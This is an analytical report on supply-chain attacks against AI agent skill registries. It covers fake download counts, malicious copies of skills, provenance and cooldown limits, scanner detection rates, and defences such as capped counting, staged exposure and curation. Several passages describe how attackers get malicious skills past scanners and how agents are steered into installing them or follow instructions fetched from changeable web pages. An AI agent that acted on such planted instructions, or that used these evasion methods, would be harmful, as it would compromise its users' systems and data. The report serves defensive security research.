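Nesbitt found that skills on several registries can be renamed, merged with others or transferred to a new owner, and that ordinary updates still follow the skill after these changes. A user may therefore run a stranger's code under an approval they gave to someone else. A registry could tie popularity to particular files and their owner, and reduce it when either changes.

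Modestly discounting a skill's downloads after a change of owner would have little effect on a ranking that uses logarithms. In the ClawHub-style score, a skill with 20,579 downloads gets 0.795 from its popularity. Cancelling 90% of those downloads would still leave 0.610, and cancelling 99% would leave 0.427, more than half of the original value. For a larger effect, the registry would have to cut the popularity term itself or restart the count from zero.

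Choosing what should trigger a reset is harder. If every edit triggered one, honest publishers would lose their position each time they fixed a mistake, and some would stop fixing them. A change of owner is a good trigger because it is rare and important. A request for new permissions is another, but it would have missed `postmark-mcp`, since an email tool already has permission to send email. It would also miss the many skills that don't declare what they use. Adding or changing an outside web address is worth including, though AIR didn't need to do either after the merge.

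Resetting a skill's reputation mainly protects people who are still choosing a skill. Someone whose agent already has the skill won't look at the ranking again, so the software should also hold back the update until that person approves the new owner or permissions.

### What a signature proves

Provenance is a signed record of where a package came from, usually the source repository and the automated process that built it. It would help against some impersonation. `postmark-mcp` could not have had a valid record from Postmark's official repository, and a cautious agent could have noticed that it was missing. But the agent has to know which repository to expect, and a copied project can have an authentic record that points to the copy.

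Signed records have failed to stop attacks through hijacked projects. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) describes the TanStack attack as the first documented worm to spread packages with valid provenance records. ChainDrop's packages had them too. The records were accurate because the projects' own systems had built the malicious versions. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that provenance verifies the build, not the source code. Snyk points out that GitHub's "verified" badge on a change doesn't show that the maintainer authorised it.

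The attacker behind the Paperclip copies used a different method for one of the PyPI packages. Its public source code was harmless, but instead of using that code, the automated process fetched and published a malicious file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. A record naming the repository would have been true, and anyone who read the main code there would have found nothing wrong.

Nesbitt reports that skills mostly lack signed provenance. Some registries offer it for plugins but not for skills, which is odd, since skills can direct an agent to run code too.

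### How much would waiting help?

A cooldown keeps software from installing a new version of a package until that version has been public for some days. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks on packages. In eight of them, the malicious version was available for less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have blocked those eight.

Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. They also include only attacks that someone discovered, and an undiscovered attack has no end date to count.

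The compromises of 2026 support the idea. Every attack in the table was spotted or removed within about a day. Willison (2026) reports that by September, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, waited three days by default. That would have been long enough for nearly all of these attacks. The exception is part of the Trivy attack, where the attackers replaced the code behind existing version labels. The altered code would have passed a wait counted from the release date, because those versions were already old, but a content hash would have exposed the change.

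Fast detection alone does not protect everyone. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* shows that the attack reached the company on 11 May, even though an outside researcher had noticed the packages within 20 minutes.

If everyone waited before installing new versions, there would be fewer early users to notice problems. This would matter more for an attack like xz, which somebody discovered after finding a new version slow, than for attacks like TanStack and ChainDrop, which researchers and monitoring software caught by examining new packages. Attackers could also write malware that stays inactive until the wait is over. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* makes this point and recommends cooldowns only as a backup.

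The figures for agent tools are much less encouraging.

| Tool | Malicious version appeared | Public report or removal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| `postmark-mcp` | 17 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 8 days |
| Paperclip copies | 11 July 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 22 days |
| TrojanPony copies | July 2026 | 26 November 2026 | About four months or more |

The date of the `postmark-mcp` report comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. A seven-day wait would have ended before the public warning in all three cases, although private monitoring may have warned some users earlier. A 30-day wait would still have been in effect when the public warning came in the first two.

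The wait must also restart whenever the files change. The Paperclip copies first appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, so a seven-day rule based on the age of the listing would have let them through on 12 July, one day after they became malicious. No waiting period would have caught AIR's skill, because the harmful page had no version and could change at any time.

Waiting also delays security fixes. Dependabot lets updates skip the wait if they fix a flaw with a published security advisory, as Woodruff explains in a Hacker News discussion with compumike. Woodruff accepts that most flaws are ordinary mistakes, but thinks a hijacked package is more immediately dangerous than most of them. A participant in the cooldown thread objects that attackers would target any exemption. The exemption is fairly safe if an independent database decides which updates qualify, but useless if publishers can label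 their own updates as urgent.

Fixes without an advisory still arrive late, and there seems to be no good measurement of the harm this causes. For skills the harm is probably small, because most updates only change instructions. The benefit of delaying updates will also be small until researchers check new skills as quickly as they check new packages on PyPI. Nesbitt writes that a new version of a skill now usually reaches agents as soon as its publisher releases it, so the first people to install it are the ones testing it.

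## How much can automated scanning catch?

Registries rely mostly on scanners to check new skills and label them safe, suspicious or malicious. Scanners catch most malicious skills that do little to hide their purpose. But they also flag many good skills, and an attacker who tests a skill against a scanner first can often get it through. Fake popularity can then send many users to the few malicious skills that pass.

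### Four ways to inspect a skill

The easiest method is to look for known malware. According to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*, ClawHub calculates a content hash of each uploaded skill and looks it up in the records of VirusTotal, a service that pools results from dozens of security companies. If there is no match, ClawHub sends the skill to VirusTotal for closer analysis. A match with known malware is strong evidence that a skill is malicious, but a newly written skill won't have one.

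Code rules search for fixed patterns. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), ClawHub's rules check for patterns such as access to passwords, exposed keys and installation from untrusted sources. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that rules are fast and easy to audit, but can miss a familiar attack in a new form or a harmful instruction in ordinary prose.

A language model can review a skill's instructions and code together to assess whether they suit the skill's stated purpose. This can catch harmful requests written in plain language, but misleading text in the skill can also influence the model's assessment. A test run in an isolated environment gives direct evidence of what the skill does, but only during the test.

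Researchers often run only the skills that already look suspicious. According to Pandey and colleagues, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills, ran the 4,287 that looked suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious. Any malicious skill that looked harmless in the initial screening was never run. Pandey and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing which skills to run without screening them for signs of danger.

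### What ClawHub and skills.sh run

By September 2026, ClawHub's audits drew on VirusTotal, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G scanner, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. ClawHub's own scanner, ClawScan, evaluates their findings alongside the skill's files. It checks whether the skill discloses any powerful feature and needs it for its stated purpose, and doesn't treat such a feature as malicious in itself. The published list of checks doesn't include a test run of the skill.

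Each audit produces one of six labels. "Pass" means ClawHub found no visible issue above low risk. "Review" and "Warn" mean the user should read the findings or take extra care, "Malicious" means the user should not install the skill, and "Pending" and "Error" mean there is no result. A separate risk level measures how much power the skill has. OpenClaw gives the example of a publishing tool that gets "Review" and a medium risk level because it can act through the user's account, even though nothing suggests bad intent.

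The registry skills.sh shows separate audits from Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk. In one audit (skills.sh, 2026), Gen Agent Trust Hub rates a skill as a critical risk and warns people not to use the web addresses it contains.

### How well do scanners detect known attacks?

Wang and colleagues compared six scanners on 200 real skills, half of them malicious. One was their own scanner, MalSkills. It looks for sensitive operations, such as reading a file or sending data, then uses a language model to determine whether operations in different files together form an attack. This table counts labels such as "suspicious" as neither detections nor false alarms.

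| Scanner | Malicious skills detected, out of 100 | Good skills called malicious, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 93 | 22 |
| MalSkills | 92 | 5 |
| Caterpillar | 82 | 40 |
| Skill-Sec-Scan | 40 | 50 |
| MASB | 9 | 10 |
| Nova-Proximity | 4 | 25 |

The choice of scanner evidently matters a great deal. Nova-Proximity relies mainly on fixed text patterns and missed nearly all malicious skills. MASB includes test runs but first filters skills with simple rules, which probably excluded many malicious ones before they could be tested.

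Language models help most by reducing false alarms. When Wang and colleagues removed the language model's final assessment from MalSkills, the scanner still caught 82 malicious skills but also flagged 49 good ones. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) reports a similar result from SkillSpector run without a language model. SkillSpector flagged 39 of the 53 skills Churchill's company used and advised against installing 15, almost all of them official plugins.

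The result also depends on which language model the scanner uses. With five models from early 2026, MalSkills detected between 70 and 95 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged between 5 and 24 of the good ones. Newer models may do better. The test also favours scanners somewhat, because its malicious skills came from attacks that someone had already discovered.

### What scanning has found on public registries

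Wang and colleagues then ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries, and it flagged 620. Two researchers read each one, with a third settling disagreements, and they confirmed 400 as malicious.

Of the 400 skills, 262 were on ClawHub, skills.sh or Skills Directory, which all already scanned their listings, and nobody had reported these skills before. The scanners had not kept them off the registries, but may have flagged some of them, because ClawHub leaves suspicious skills available with a warning. The registries had not yet confirmed the findings when the study came out.

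*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* reports that Snyk's researchers examined 3,984 skills in February 2026, and their scanner found critical problems in 534. The researchers didn't have time to read all 534, but they confirmed that 76 of the skills they examined were malicious. Eight of the 76 were still available on ClawHub when the report came out.

Snyk reports that its critical-level detectors caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. But the researchers had found those malicious skills by checking what the scanner flagged, so the catch rate is weak evidence of how many malicious skills the scanner misses. With no false alarms in 100 skills, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean about 1,900 false alarms on a registry of 64,000.

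VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills in early February, when the service had analysed just over 3,000. By October its collection was much larger, and VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills. Its main finding is that a scanner or a person can judge only the instructions they see, which is a reason for caution about every count in this section.

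Pandey and colleagues tried to measure how many threats their own scan had missed. They picked 140 skills at random from those it had rated benign, read every file and found no threat. From this they calculate that at most about 2.1% of the benign-rated skills are likely to be malicious. This suggests that few of those skills are malicious, but it doesn't show that the scanner is good at catching threats. If 1 skill in 300 is malicious, a random set of 140 unscanned skills would contain no malicious ones about 63% of the time.

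### Why good skills look suspicious

Scanners differ widely in how many skills they flag as dangerous. Holzbauer and colleagues collected the results of scanners that the registries used in March 2026 and ran Cisco's scanner on ClawHub and skills.sh.

| Scanner | Share of ClawHub skills flagged | Share of skills.sh skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | 41.9% | – |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | – |
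| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Gen Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.8% |
| Snyk | – | 7.7% |
| Socket | – | 3.8% |

Cisco's scanner flagged similar shares of the skills on ClawHub and skills.sh, but the registries' own scanners flagged a share several times as large on ClawHub. Most of that gap probably comes from differences between the registries' scanners.

Combining scanners doesn't solve the problem. When five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would remove almost a third of the skills, while blocking only those that all five flagged would remove almost none.

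Scanners raise many false alarms because they check a skill without the project it belongs to. A skill that connects to a company's servers with a password looks dangerous on its own, but makes sense if the surrounding repository contains that company's software. Holzbauer and colleagues took a random sample of skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model scanner had flagged, and compared 2,887 of them with their repositories. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The sample left out ClawHub, whose skills have no linked repository.

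The 0.52% figure probably underestimates the malicious share. It counts only cases where the repository itself looked suspicious, whereas by another measure in the study, 121 skills (4.2%) had weak support from their repositories. Two researchers checked the method by reading 18 repositories and judged all of them harmless, but with a sample that small, as many as 15% could be malicious.

Repository context also works poorly against imitation. The malicious Paperclip skills were in a copy of the real project's code, so they would probably have matched the rest of the repository closely. AIR's test skill was in a genuine collection. A registry that used context to clear flagged skills would benefit from first checking whether the repository is the original.

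Cost is not a serious obstacle. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about one cent per comparison, so checking 64,000 skills this way would cost about $620.

### When malicious skills are rare

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 64,000 skills, 1% of them malicious, and its scanner detects 90% of the malicious skills but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The scanner would flag 576 malicious skills and 3,168 good ones.

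- Of the 640 malicious skills, the scanner flags 576 and passes 64.
- Of the 63,360 good skills, it flags 3,168.
- A flagged skill therefore has a 576 in 3,744 chance of being malicious, or about 15%.

About 1 in 940 skills that pass the scan is malicious, compared with 1 in 100 before scanning. But more than five-sixths of the skills it flags come from honest publishers.

The true share of malicious skills may be below 1%. The security company ESET puts it at about 1 in 300, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*. The 400 that Wang and colleagues confirmed come to about 1 in 375, though MalSkills must have missed some. The false-alarm rate may be lower too. MalSkills wrongly flagged 5% of the good skills in the 200-skill test but only about 0.15% of those on the seven registries, presumably because the test contained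 harder cases. This table shows how much these differences matter, with detection still at 90%.

| Malicious share | False-alarm rate | Malicious skills that pass | Good skills flagged | Chance that a flagged skill is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 64 | 3,168 | 15% |
| 1 in 300 | 5% | 21 | 3,189 | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.15% | 21 | 96 | 67% |

The same scanner can be reliable on one registry but raise mostly false alarms on another where malicious skills are rarer. On ClawHub, where researchers confirmed about 0.6% of skills as malicious, 91% of MalSkills' flags were correct. On Skills Directory, where they confirmed only 0.07%, 26% were correct.

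Missing 64 of 640 malicious skills would be a good result if users spread themselves evenly over the listings. With 100,000 installs spread that way, scanning and blocking would cut malicious installs from 1,000 to about 106. But if an attacker uses fake downloads to put one of the 64 in first place for a query that leads to 1% of all installs, and every agent takes the first result, that skill alone gets 1,000 installs, which cancels the benefit of scanning.

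### Limits that a better scanner won't remove

The meaning of a command often depends on facts outside the skill. For example, the safety of installing software from the internet depends on whether the address belongs to a trustworthy company or a thief. Legitimate skills can also contain strange code. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* found a workaround in Anthropic's official skills for Office documents that would be alarming in a stranger's skill. Cisco's scanner rated it as a low or medium risk, apparently because the script contains an explanation. That explanation is probably true, but a scanner can't always check whether such explanations are.

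A scan also covers only what existed when it ran. A registry can scan a skill again when its files change, which would have given it a chance to catch the later Paperclip versions. It can't easily do the same for material that a skill loads from elsewhere. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills relied on code or instructions from web addresses whose content could change at any time. One was Moltbook's own skill, which told agents to fetch updated instructions from the site regularly. Nothing suggests that Moltbook abused this, but Snyk points out that the site's operator could have directed all 1.5 million of its users.

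Attackers can test their skills against a scanner that doesn't change. If each new version had an independent 10% chance of passing, an attacker who tried 22 versions would have a 90% chance of getting at least one through. The attacker could lose an account with each failed upload, but Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners are publicly available, so anyone can run them privately as often as they like. A secret scanner would be harder to test against, but outside researchers couldn't find its mistakes, and attackers could still learn from the labels it gave their uploads. The 90% detection rate in the example is therefore realistic only for attackers who don't test their skills first.

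Malicious skills have passed automated scanners in both tests and real attacks. Trail of Bits, a security firm, got malicious test skills past ClawHub's, Cisco's and all three skills.sh scanners, and made three of its four skills in under an hour. The Next Web reports that AIR's test skill also passed Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners. The TrojanPony copy on skills.sh passed too, and Unit 42 found a malicious skill on ClawHub that both ClawScan and VirusTotal had missed.

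A scanner can detect a problem in a skill without stopping anyone from installing it. When OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal, it said that ClawHub would approve benign skills automatically, block malicious ones and leave suspicious ones available with a warning.

Saha and colleagues measured the effect of this policy with a local copy of ClawHub's checks, consisting of code rules, a language-model review and VirusTotal. They took 47 real skills that passed every check and made two versions of each by adding a plainly malicious instruction. The checks flagged all 94 resulting skills but classified only 68.2% as malicious, so the rest would have stayed available with a warning. When the researchers disguised the instructions, between 36.5% and 100% of the skills avoided a block, depending on the method. ClawHub now uses more scanners than this copy did, so its current results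 may be better.

If ClawHub had also blocked the skills its March 2026 scanner marked as suspicious, it could have removed up to 42% of the skills scanned, most of them probably harmless. The registry has to reduce its false alarms before it can adopt a stricter policy.

### Should a scanner decide what to trust?

Trail of Bits argues that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills, and that organisations with sensitive systems should avoid open registries and use curated catalogues. The evidence supports this view for attackers who make an effort. An attacker willing to spend $600 on fake accounts would surely take an hour to get a skill past the scanner first.

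Snyk's researchers also warn that their scanner can't guarantee security, but they think holding every skill with a critical finding until a person has read it would stop a very large class of current attacks. The evidence supports this, since ClawHavoc relied on near-identical copies and the checks that Saha and colleagues reproduced detected all 94 plainly malicious skills. Without scanning, attackers could go back to uploading crude malware in bulk, and moderators would have to find it by hand.

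These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a registry can use a scanner to choose which skills a person reviews first without treating a passed scan as proof that a skill is safe. In the 64,000-skill example, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flagged skill would need about 620 hours, compared with 10,700 hours for the whole registry. Honest publishers whose skills were flagged would face a delay instead of a ban. The reviewer would not see the 64 malicious skills that passed, so scanning is a reasonable way to save labour, but a passed scan is a poor reason to give a skill high privileges or a high rank.

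### When an agent reads "passed" as permission

A "Pass" on ClawHub comes with advice to use one's own judgement, and OpenClaw called the VirusTotal result "one more data point" for people deciding what to trust. But an agent told by its owner to install only skills that pass may reasonably conclude that any skill with a "Pass" is allowed. If the scanner has missed a malicious skill, the agent then installs it without a second check. Since every agent sees the same label, one mistake affects all of them.

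Once a skill has a "Pass", the attacker only has to get the agent to choose it over the other skills that passed, and fake downloads can help with that.

The rules for missing results also matter. An agent that searches soon after a skill appears may find the label "Pending", and someone has to decide whether the agent should wait. One VirusTotal plugin checks files for an agent while it works (VirusTotal, 2026). By default, the agent continues if VirusTotal is unreachable. Owners can turn on blocking, but only for files that exactly match ones VirusTotal has already flagged. Continuing without a result is convenient when someone is watching the agent, but an unattended agent would be safer if it stopped.

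Approving one skill can also let in others. Snyk audited a skill on skills.sh and warned that it directs the agent to fetch and install more skills from ClawHub. If the agent treats approval of the first skill as covering the skills it recommends, it may install packages that neither the agent's owner nor the first scanner has checked.

Even a correct "Pass" is a poor measure of how much damage a skill could do if it were carelessly written or later changed hands. Pandey and colleagues rated about one skill in twenty as a threat, but judged that a quarter created serious exposure and found that seven in ten had at least one elevated capability, such as running commands. An owner could let the agent install a skill without asking only if the skill has both a "Pass" and a low risk level. But if most useful skills have powerful capabilities, the agent would ask often, and an owner who gets dozens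 of questions a week may start approving them without reading.

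## How can a registry limit what fake popularity buys?

Some malicious skills will pass every scanner and some fake accounts will look real, so a registry also needs to reduce what attackers gain from fake popularity. It can count users more carefully, give popularity less weight in search, or let new skills reach only a few agents at first. Attacks that need no fake users require other measures, such as verified names, curated catalogues and fast removal. An agent's owner can also limit what any skill may do, however popular it looks.

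### Counting users instead of requests

ClawHub lets one internet address make 1,200 download requests a minute, according to OpenClaw. This limit protects the servers but still allows about 1.7 million requests a day. A separate daily limit per identity protects the download count, so all those requests add at most one to a skill's count for the day. ClawHub also accepts a user's address only from trusted servers at the edge of its network, so a request can't claim to come from a different address.

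The daily limit applies to each skill separately, which helps attackers who publish copies. Thirty addresses that give one skill 300 downloads in ten days can do the same for a hundred copies of it with almost no extra effort. A registry could instead split each identity's daily influence among the skills it downloads that day, so an address that fetched a hundred skills would add a hundredth of a download to each. Honest users who try many skills in one day would lose influence too, but probably few people do that.

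ClawHub already counts installs only from logged-in users, and it misses those who turn reporting off. The user's own software reports each install, so an attacker with an account could presumably report one without installing anything. The count's reliability therefore depends on how trustworthy the accounts are.

Continued use would be a better sign of a useful skill than a single download. An earlier version of ClawHub collected something close to this. When a user ran the `sync` command, ClawHub received a full list of the skills on their machine, grouped by folder, according to OpenClaw. ClawHub now receives one report per installation and none when a user removes the skill, OpenClaw explains. The new method protects privacy better, since a list of someone's skills could reveal their bank, their employer or an illness.

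Measuring continued use would filter out most mirrors and scanners. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that a mirror downloads each version once, usually on the day of publication, whereas a real user may still have the skill a month later. It also warns that filtering out bots is never fully accurate. Fake accounts can report continued use too, but each report gives the registry another chance to detect that the accounts are acting together.

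A registry can also limit how much any one group of users contributes:

counted downloads = Σ_g min(n_g, c)

n_g is the number of downloads from group g, and c is the most any group can add to the count. A skill might have 500 downloads from one rented network and 100 from 80 other networks, each supplying at most 10. If c is 10, the skill's count falls from 600 to 110.

Xiong and colleagues recommend this kind of limit for ratings of AI agents on blockchains, with addresses grouped by who funded them. They would extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every address the owner funded. They would also limit each reviewer's contribution, after finding that one reviewer on the Base blockchain had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They also recommend making influence cost more where more money is at stake, for example by requiring a deposit that raters lose if someone successfully disputes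 their rating.

Grouping accounts by shared funding can wrongly link strangers who use the same exchange. Under a cap, they would lose part of their influence, which is much milder than a ban. Grouping by network can also wrongly link people, because a university or mobile phone company may put thousands of real people behind a few addresses. Attackers with enough money can avoid the cap by using household connections, as the group behind the fake Solidity extension planned to do.

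### Giving popularity less weight

ClawHub caps the effect of downloads on search. The level of a cap matters, but its effect is easy to get backwards. The table compares four invented rules applied to the ClawHub-style score, using natural logarithms.

| Rule | New skill with no downloads | Same skill with 300 fake downloads | Established skill with 20,579 downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0 | 0.457 | 0.795 |
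| Ignore downloads above 100 | 0 | 0.369 | 0.369 |
| Ignore the first 1,000 downloads | 0 | 0 | 0.791 |
| Ignore popularity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A low cap reduces the boost from fake downloads, but it also lets an attacker match the most popular skill on the registry with only 100 of them. If the registry instead ignored the first 1,000 downloads, an attacker would need 1,300 fake ones to gain the 0.457 boost that 300 bring without a cap. That would take 130 addresses instead of 30 over ten days. But the average ClawHub skill, with 579 downloads, would get no credit for them.

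A registry that ignores popularity removes the gain from faking it, but also loses any real information in the count. This seems the better choice for the results that agents receive, if the registry has another way to order close matches, because an agent can read and compare the candidates itself but cannot tell which downloads were real.

Agents may still encounter a count elsewhere after a registry removes it from search. On ClawHub's front page, each plugin category shows eight packages, with the registry's chosen packages first and the rest in order of downloads. Top ClawHub Skills, a skill listed on ClawHub, connects agents to an outside service that ranks skills by downloads or stars. The skill has a "Pass" and may be harmless, but an agent that relies on it bypasses the cap in search.

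Once popularity counts for little, publishers compete on wording. One publisher wrote on DEV Community, a site for programmers, about uploading 13 video-editing skills to ClawHub. Only two appeared in search results in the first three days. By the fifth day, twelve ranked first for their chosen keywords, and the publisher had changed only their names and descriptions. This takes even less effort than faking downloads, and counting distinct users would not reveal it.

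A registry could shuffle listings whose scores are nearly equal. If a malicious copy and the original each appeared first half the time, each would get about half of the choices, even from models that strongly favour the first listing. Shuffling alone would reward cloning, though, since an attacker with three copies would appear first in three searches out of four. The registry would also have to group near-identical listings and show one from each group.

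A registry could also give each skill the same tasks in an isolated environment and rank it by how often it succeeds. Fake users would not affect this ranking. The registry would need about 200 runs of each skill to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%. For 64,000 skills, that is 12.8 million runs, or $128,000 at one cent each, and the registry would have to repeat some of them after updates. It could avoid most of this cost by testing only the leading candidates for common requests.

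Publishers would learn to do well on the test, and a malicious skill that also did its advertised job might earn first place on performance. Tests are therefore a good replacement for popularity as evidence of usefulness, but not for security checks.

### Letting new skills reach only a few agents

A registry can reduce the harm from a bad ranking by limiting how quickly a new skill spreads. Silverfort's test skill ran about 3,900 times in six days, an average of about 650 times a day. If the registry had capped it at 50 executions a day, it would have run at most 300 times, provided detection still took six days.

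Staged exposure works only if someone uses the extra time to inspect the skill. If scanners or researchers examine new listings on a fixed schedule, fewer executions won't delay them, and the cap prevents more than nine-tenths of the harm. If a malicious skill is discovered only when a victim complains, slower spread also delays discovery. A skill that takes 3,900 executions to arouse suspicion would reach that number after 78 days under the cap, having done as much harm as it would without the cap.

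ClawHub doesn't count executions, so it can't currently enforce a daily limit on them. It could limit new installs, but skills already installed would keep running. With ten new installs a day and five executions a day on each machine, a malicious skill would run 50 times on the first day and 300 times on the sixth. The six-day total would be 1,050, well above 300 but far below 3,900.

The registry would raise the limit on daily installs in steps. A skill might start at ten a day, move to a hundred after two weeks and a human review, and have no limit after two months. Download counts should not help a skill move up, because fake accounts could inflate them. A change to the skill's files should move it back to an earlier step, for the same reason that a waiting period has to restart.

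Capping only the executions of each individual skill would encourage attackers to publish copies. One ClawHavoc account published 677 malicious packages, which at 50 executions a day each could together have run 33,850 times a day. The same cap therefore has to apply to the combined executions of all a publisher's skills. Even then, ClawHavoc's twelve accounts could have reached 600 executions a day, or 3,600 in six days, almost as many as Silverfort's single uncapped skill.

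One person can also publish under several names, because any logged-in ClawHub user can create an organisation and publish through it. A limit on each publisher name would therefore do little unless it covered all the names that one person controls. FakeGit, which used about 6,600 GitHub profiles, would have escaped even that rule. To limit an operation like that, the registry would need a shared limit for listings with similar text, files or web addresses. Honest developers who adapt the same template would sometimes share a limit with strangers, so they would need a way to appeal.

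ClawHub uses a simpler, two-step version of staged exposure. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a new release stays out of search and can't be installed until automated checks pass, and after that everyone can get it. A graded version would be harder on honest newcomers. If 10,000 people wanted a new skill in its first week, a limit of 50 installs a day would allow only 350 of them to install it that week. The registry could let well-known publishers start with a higher limit, but their accounts would then be more valuable to steal.

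### What a verified name proves

Anyone who publishes to the official MCP registry must first prove control of the name they use. A publisher who logs in through GitHub as `alice` can publish only under names that begin with `io.github.alice`, according to the MCP Registry. To use a name based on a domain, such as `com.example`, a publisher must prove control of that domain. They can do this through the domain's DNS records or its website, according to the registry's description on pkg.go.dev, a site that documents Go software.

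These rules would have kept the malicious `postmark-mcp` from using Postmark's domain as its name. But its developer, like the attacker who copied Paperclip, could still have verified a name based on a GitHub account they controlled. Verification shows who controls a name, not whether the code is safe. The MCP Registry leaves scanning server code to others.

Verification does almost nothing to stop fake downloads, and it makes posing as several publishers only slightly harder, because GitHub accounts are easy to get. It also fails if an attacker takes over the verified account. GitHub's *Applying for publisher verification for your organization* requires organisations to have a verified domain, a contact address and two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Two-factor authentication is probably the most useful of these against account theft, though a thief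 with a stolen publishing token may not need to log in at all.

ClawHub applies a similar rule to plugins. A package named `@openclaw/example` can come only from someone with publishing rights for `openclaw`. Skills get weaker protection, since two publishers may use the same short name. ClawHub also rejects topic labels such as "verified", "official" and "trusted" on skills. An attacker can presumably still put those words in the description, and Saha and colleagues found that one sentence there often changes an agent's choice.

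In a dispute over a name, the rightful owner has to prove their claim. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub's staff accept evidence such as a project's GitHub history, proof of a domain, or control of the same name on npm or PyPI. An established company can supply this easily, but a hobbyist whose project exists only on ClawHub may have nothing to show. If an owner deletes a skill, another publisher can take its short name after 30 days.

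### Curated catalogues and company allowlists

A fake count can't by itself get a skill into a curated catalogue. Trail of Bits advises organisations to build their own catalogues and publishes a reviewed collection called `skills-curated`. It also notes that Anthropic lets organisations manage the plugins available to their staff. The open-source registry described in agentic-community's *Security Scanner* automatically scans each tool server that someone adds, and stores the server in a disabled state if it finds a serious problem.

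A company can adopt an allowlist, a list of the only skills its agents may install, without waiting for a public registry to improve. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs alone from shared environments in which its power to act is limited. A company controls its own allowlist but not the ranking formula on ClawHub.

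Limiting agents to reviewed skills can exclude most of a registry. At ten minutes a skill, a company could review 200 skills in about 33 hours, but that is only 0.3% of a registry with 64,000. If every skill changed once a month and each change took as long to review, keeping the list current would take another 33 hours a month. Many companies may need no more than 200 skills. An individual whose agent handles unusual tasks would more often need a skill that isn't on the list, and might turn the restriction off.

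Curators can make mistakes, and attackers can target them directly, as AIR did when it got its test skill into a popular collection. Reviewing every update solves this problem, but has the drawback just described. A curator who uses downloads to decide what to review next also gives fake accounts some influence over the catalogue. The curator could avoid this by choosing candidates from users' requests or at random.

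Curation also gives the curator power over competitors. A smaller company with a better package for AI models can't overtake the three large companies that ClawHub places first, however many real users it wins. According to the release notes for *0.16.0*, ClawHub also began to trust OpenClaw's own verified plugin packages by default. That is a sensible security decision if OpenClaw protects its accounts well, but it also gives the registry operator's own products an advantage.

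Several curators working from one public list would weaken that power. The official MCP registry allows this. Directories that copy its entries can add user ratings, download counts and scan results, according to the MCP Registry's *Registry Aggregators*. Users could then choose a curator they trust. But each directory with its own ratings would need its own protection from fake accounts, and small directories may have few people to provide it.

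### Reports, false reports and removal

User reports can remove a malicious skill that every scanner has missed, but a Sybil attacker can also use them to hide a rival's skill. Under ClawHub's earlier rule, this took four accounts. ClawHub says each user could have up to 20 active reports, so the same four accounts could have hidden 20 skills at once. If a report stopped being active once the skill was hidden, those accounts could have kept hiding skills indefinitely.

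ClawHub has since changed its rules, at least for plugins and other packages. Reports on these go into a queue for moderators and don't hide or block anything by themselves. Reports on skills also go into a queue. False reports now waste moderators' time instead of hiding honest work. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could file 20 reports from each, and those 20,000 reports would take about 1,700 hours to check at five minutes apiece. Moderators could reduce that by reviewing all reports on a skill together and prioritizing users whose earlier reports proved right.

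A malicious skill stays available until a moderator reviews it, which may take time. A registry could let several reports reduce a skill's reach for a day without removing it. False reports would then do limited damage, and real ones would slow the attack while a moderator reviewed the skill.

Automatic penalties for publishers carry a similar risk. ClawHub checks daily for signs of publisher abuse. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, a publisher who passes the threshold for a possible ban may get an automatic warning, and ClawHub may act against the account if the signs persist after a deadline. Less certain signs don't lead to automatic action. The document doesn't specify the signs, but if they include a surge of fake downloads, an attacker could get a rival banned by buying downloads for it. It would be safer to stop counting suspicious downloads first, and to punish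 a publisher only with evidence that the publisher arranged them.

Moderators also need penalties that differ in scope. Tessl's *clawhub moderation* lists separate commands for withdrawing one version of a skill and for banning a user. If someone steals an honest publisher's account, moderators can withdraw the infected version and leave the publisher's other work online. With clones, they need to act on all the copies at once. The MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* classifies the same server listed under several names as spam, which moderators can remove, but it permits different servers that do the same job.

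Removal takes effect only where other systems apply it. The MCP registry marks a bad server as "deleted" but leaves its entry readable, so the operators of registries that copied the entry have to check for the new status and decide what to do. Detection doesn't guarantee prompt removal either. Security researchers at JFrog publicly described a malicious ClawHub skill called `omnicogg` in March 2026, and Unit 42 could still download it in mid-May.

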